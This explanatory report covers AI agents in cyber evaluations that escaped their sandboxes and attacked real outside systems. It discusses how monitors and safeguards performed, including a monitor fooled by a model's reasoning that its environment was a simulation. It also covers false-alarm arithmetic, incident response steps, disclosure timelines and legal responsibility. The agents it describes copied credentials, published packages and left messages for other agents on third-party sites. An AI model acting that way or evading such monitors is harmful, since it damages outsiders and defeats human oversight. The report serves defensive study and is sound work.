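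The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products would have prevented the harm in its first three incidents by ending the sessions, but they would also end nearly every run of a security evaluation. When Anthropic ran them on the records of those incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Even when they scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each record, including many from before the model reached the internet.

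The incidents at Irregular often came hundreds of turns into a run, so a reviewer who samples the beginning of each run might find only permitted attacks.

Anthropic now requires its partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. This narrows the monitor's task to checking whether the action stays within that scope. The monitor can be a language model or a set of fixed rules.

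### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Take Anthropic's first review, with six break-ins in about 141,000 runs. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of such runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Real cases found: 0.99 × 6 ≈ 6
- False alarms: 0.001 × 141,000 ≈ 141
- Precision: 6 / (6 + 141) ≈ 4%

A person would have to read about 147 records to find the six break-ins. At half an hour each, that would take around 74 hours, which is reasonable. Ending a run automatically at each alarm would also be practical, since it would waste only one run in 1,000. But reviewers who find nothing in 24 out of 25 alarms may stop reading carefully.

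Many more harmless runs would be flagged if the 0.1% applied to each action instead of each run. With 1,000 actions per run and independent errors, 63% of harmless runs, or about 89,000 of the 141,000, would raise at least one false alarm. To keep the number of flagged runs at 141, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in a million. A vendor's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the vendor specifies whether it is per action or per run.

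The fixed signals in the table avoid much of this problem. A successful connection from a sealed environment is almost always worth investigating, even if the agent did nothing harmful with it, because it shows the seal has failed.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed the January incident. Anthropic then ran a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of subagents (agents started by another agent), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

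The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to the second stage, where Claude reviewed each one. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly reassuring because the search was so broad, but Anthropic has not published its recall. The search found all four known incidents, but if those incidents were independent, its recall could still be as low as about 47%. The researchers also knew about all four when they designed the search. A better test would be to hide newly made examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic also has not reported how many alarms the second stage raised. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 9,200 false alarms.

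A search can also miss runs because nobody included them, as Anthropic's first search did. Evaluators can check for missing runs by comparing the list of searched runs with an independent source, such as the model provider's billing records.

METR also searched its records and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. OpenAI told ITPro, in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, that it is prioritising its review by the type and severity of the effect on outsiders. This makes sense when there are too many runs to examine at once, but the owners of less seriously affected systems may wait longer to be told.

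### How the safeguards did in a replay

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Live monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have stopped or redirected two of the three attacks |
| A monitor that reads the records afterwards, including the model's reasoning | Would have flagged two of the three |

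The live monitors did best, but Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch exactly this behaviour, and it gives no error rate for them. They could do worse on a new type of incident. When a monitor raises an alarm, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Auto mode would have blocked most of the actions by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but few of those by the internal research model.

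The monitor that read the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's account that the environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions, up from about 1%. But in the research model's case, the reasoning helped because the model had described the harm in it. An evaluator could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, though this would also produce more false alarms.

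Monitoring after the session can't prevent harm, but it can help people learn of it sooner. OpenAI already had such a system for its internal coding agents in March, as Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It examined tool use and reasoning after a session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. With runs of 10 to 34 hours, like those at Irregular, an alarm after the session could come more than a day late.

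### Deciding in advance what stops a run

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued both times. Anthropic similarly found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

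Following a rule written before the run is easier than deciding at night whether to interrupt an expensive evaluation. A program can apply the rule automatically for the fixed signals, for example by ending the run if a sealed environment connects to the internet. When a content monitor raises an alarm, the program can pause the run until a person has read the relevant part of the record. Only someone outside the team that needs the result should be able to resume the run.

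The person on call also needs the authority and the means to stop everything. AISI's security team alerted the evaluation team, which began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour.

### The response, in order

Once an agent has reached a real system outside the test, the evaluator should:

1. Stop the run, along with any others that use the same environment.
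2. Cut egress from outside the sandbox, because programs that the agent started may keep running without it.
3. Preserve the logs, and copy the sandbox's disk before anybody deletes the machine.
4. Revoke every secret that the run exposed.
5. Remove whatever the agent published, after saving a copy as evidence.
6. Notify the people affected.
7. Search past runs for the same problem.
8. Disclose what happened.

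The first two steps keep the damage from growing. The third comes before any cleanup because cleaning up can destroy evidence of what the agent did.

The evaluator can revoke its own secrets but not those of the organisation that the agent broke into. If the agent copied somebody else's credentials, as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did, the owner of those credentials has to revoke them. The evaluator should therefore send the owner a short first notice immediately, before the fifth step.

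Published material can include packages, accounts, pull requests, comments and files on sharing services. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted, and GitHub suspended the agent's account. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents left data for other agents in comments on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers. The owners of such small sites may have no security team, so the evaluator should tell them exactly what to delete and offer help.

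The evaluator should not enter the affected system to repair it, since the evaluator has no more permission to be there than the agent had. Removing a package from a public registry does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. Fifteen systems had run the package that Mythos 5 published, so their owners needed to check for damage even after it was removed from the registry.

### Writing and sending the notice

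A useful notice gives the times the agent was active, with the time zone, and lists the systems it reached and what it read, copied or changed. It also lists the credentials to replace and the traces to look for, such as the addresses the traffic came from. It separates what the evaluator has confirmed from what is still unknown, and names a person who can answer questions and supply the evidence.

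The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released to parliament, reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September.

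OpenAI's email described the weakness and what the model had read, offered a briefing, and reported no evidence of access to patients' records. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

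The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The dates largely support the complaint. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

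OpenAI's delay lasted up to 54 days before its security team recorded the incident and at least 29 days afterward. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period. The second is harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had done, but it could have sent a brief warning first and the details later. Phoning the agency's security team and asking it to confirm receipt would probably have saved another day or two.

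### Comparing the timelines

| | Anthropic's first three incidents | AISI | OpenAI and Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity | April | 25 July | 19 June |
| Discovery | 24 July | 28 July | By 12 August |
| Notice to those affected | 27 July, to those it could reach | By 4 August for GitHub | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 4 August | By 24 September |

AISI discovered its incident much faster than Anthropic discovered its own because an alarm went off while the agents were still running. Anthropic had no such alarm, but it acted quickly once its review began. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, before it had identified the incidents, and sent notices three days after finding them. By September it had notified every affected party, including those in the fourth incident.

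AISI contacted GitHub within a week of its alert. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before both organisations published their accounts. An earlier warning would have given OpenAI more time to check whether the same model was running in similar tests elsewhere.

Public disclosure can reasonably wait a little longer than the private notice, because it may help attackers exploit a weakness the owner hasn't fixed. The Australian documents show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The two sides can agree on a date, but the affected organisation shouldn't be able to postpone disclosure indefinitely when others may have the same problem.

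### Who is legally responsible

The law on this is unsettled. An incident can involve the AI developer that supplied the model, the evaluator that built the environment, the company that ran the agent, and an outsider that has no contract with any of them. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to prepare for such cases before the law is settled.

The most direct official challenge concerns OpenAI's own test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other US states wrote to the company on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. They argue that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They ask it to stop evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it can show it can run them safely. The letter is an accusation, not a court finding, and it doesn't address how to divide responsibility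 when an outside evaluator runs the test.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of records, and warned that courts could penalise it for failing to. This is a legal reason to save the logs before cleaning up. An evaluator that automatically deletes old transcripts needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it discovers an incident.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for companies that obstruct or mislead investigators, separate from any penalty for the incident itself. These powers apply to model providers, so they don't determine what an independent evaluator or a company using a coding agent would owe a victim.

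Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits it to a way of fixing the problem but doesn't accept legal liability. A developer and its evaluator could settle much of this by contract. OpenAI's review of outside testing, announced in August, also covers monitoring, rules for stopping a run and incident reporting. Irregular wants developers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which can contain confidential information from both sides.

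Such contracts don't bind the developer to an outsider whose system the agent attacks. The outsider may be unable to prove what happened, because the organisation that caused the harm holds most of the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask their model providers and other suppliers to report incidents that spread from the supplier to the company, but a small website has no such supplier.

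It is even less clear who would pay if a company's coding agent damaged someone else's system during ordinary work. The company chose the agent's permissions and credentials, while the developer trained the model and may have supplied the harness. A log of what the user asked for, what the agent did and who approved it would at least show how each contributed.
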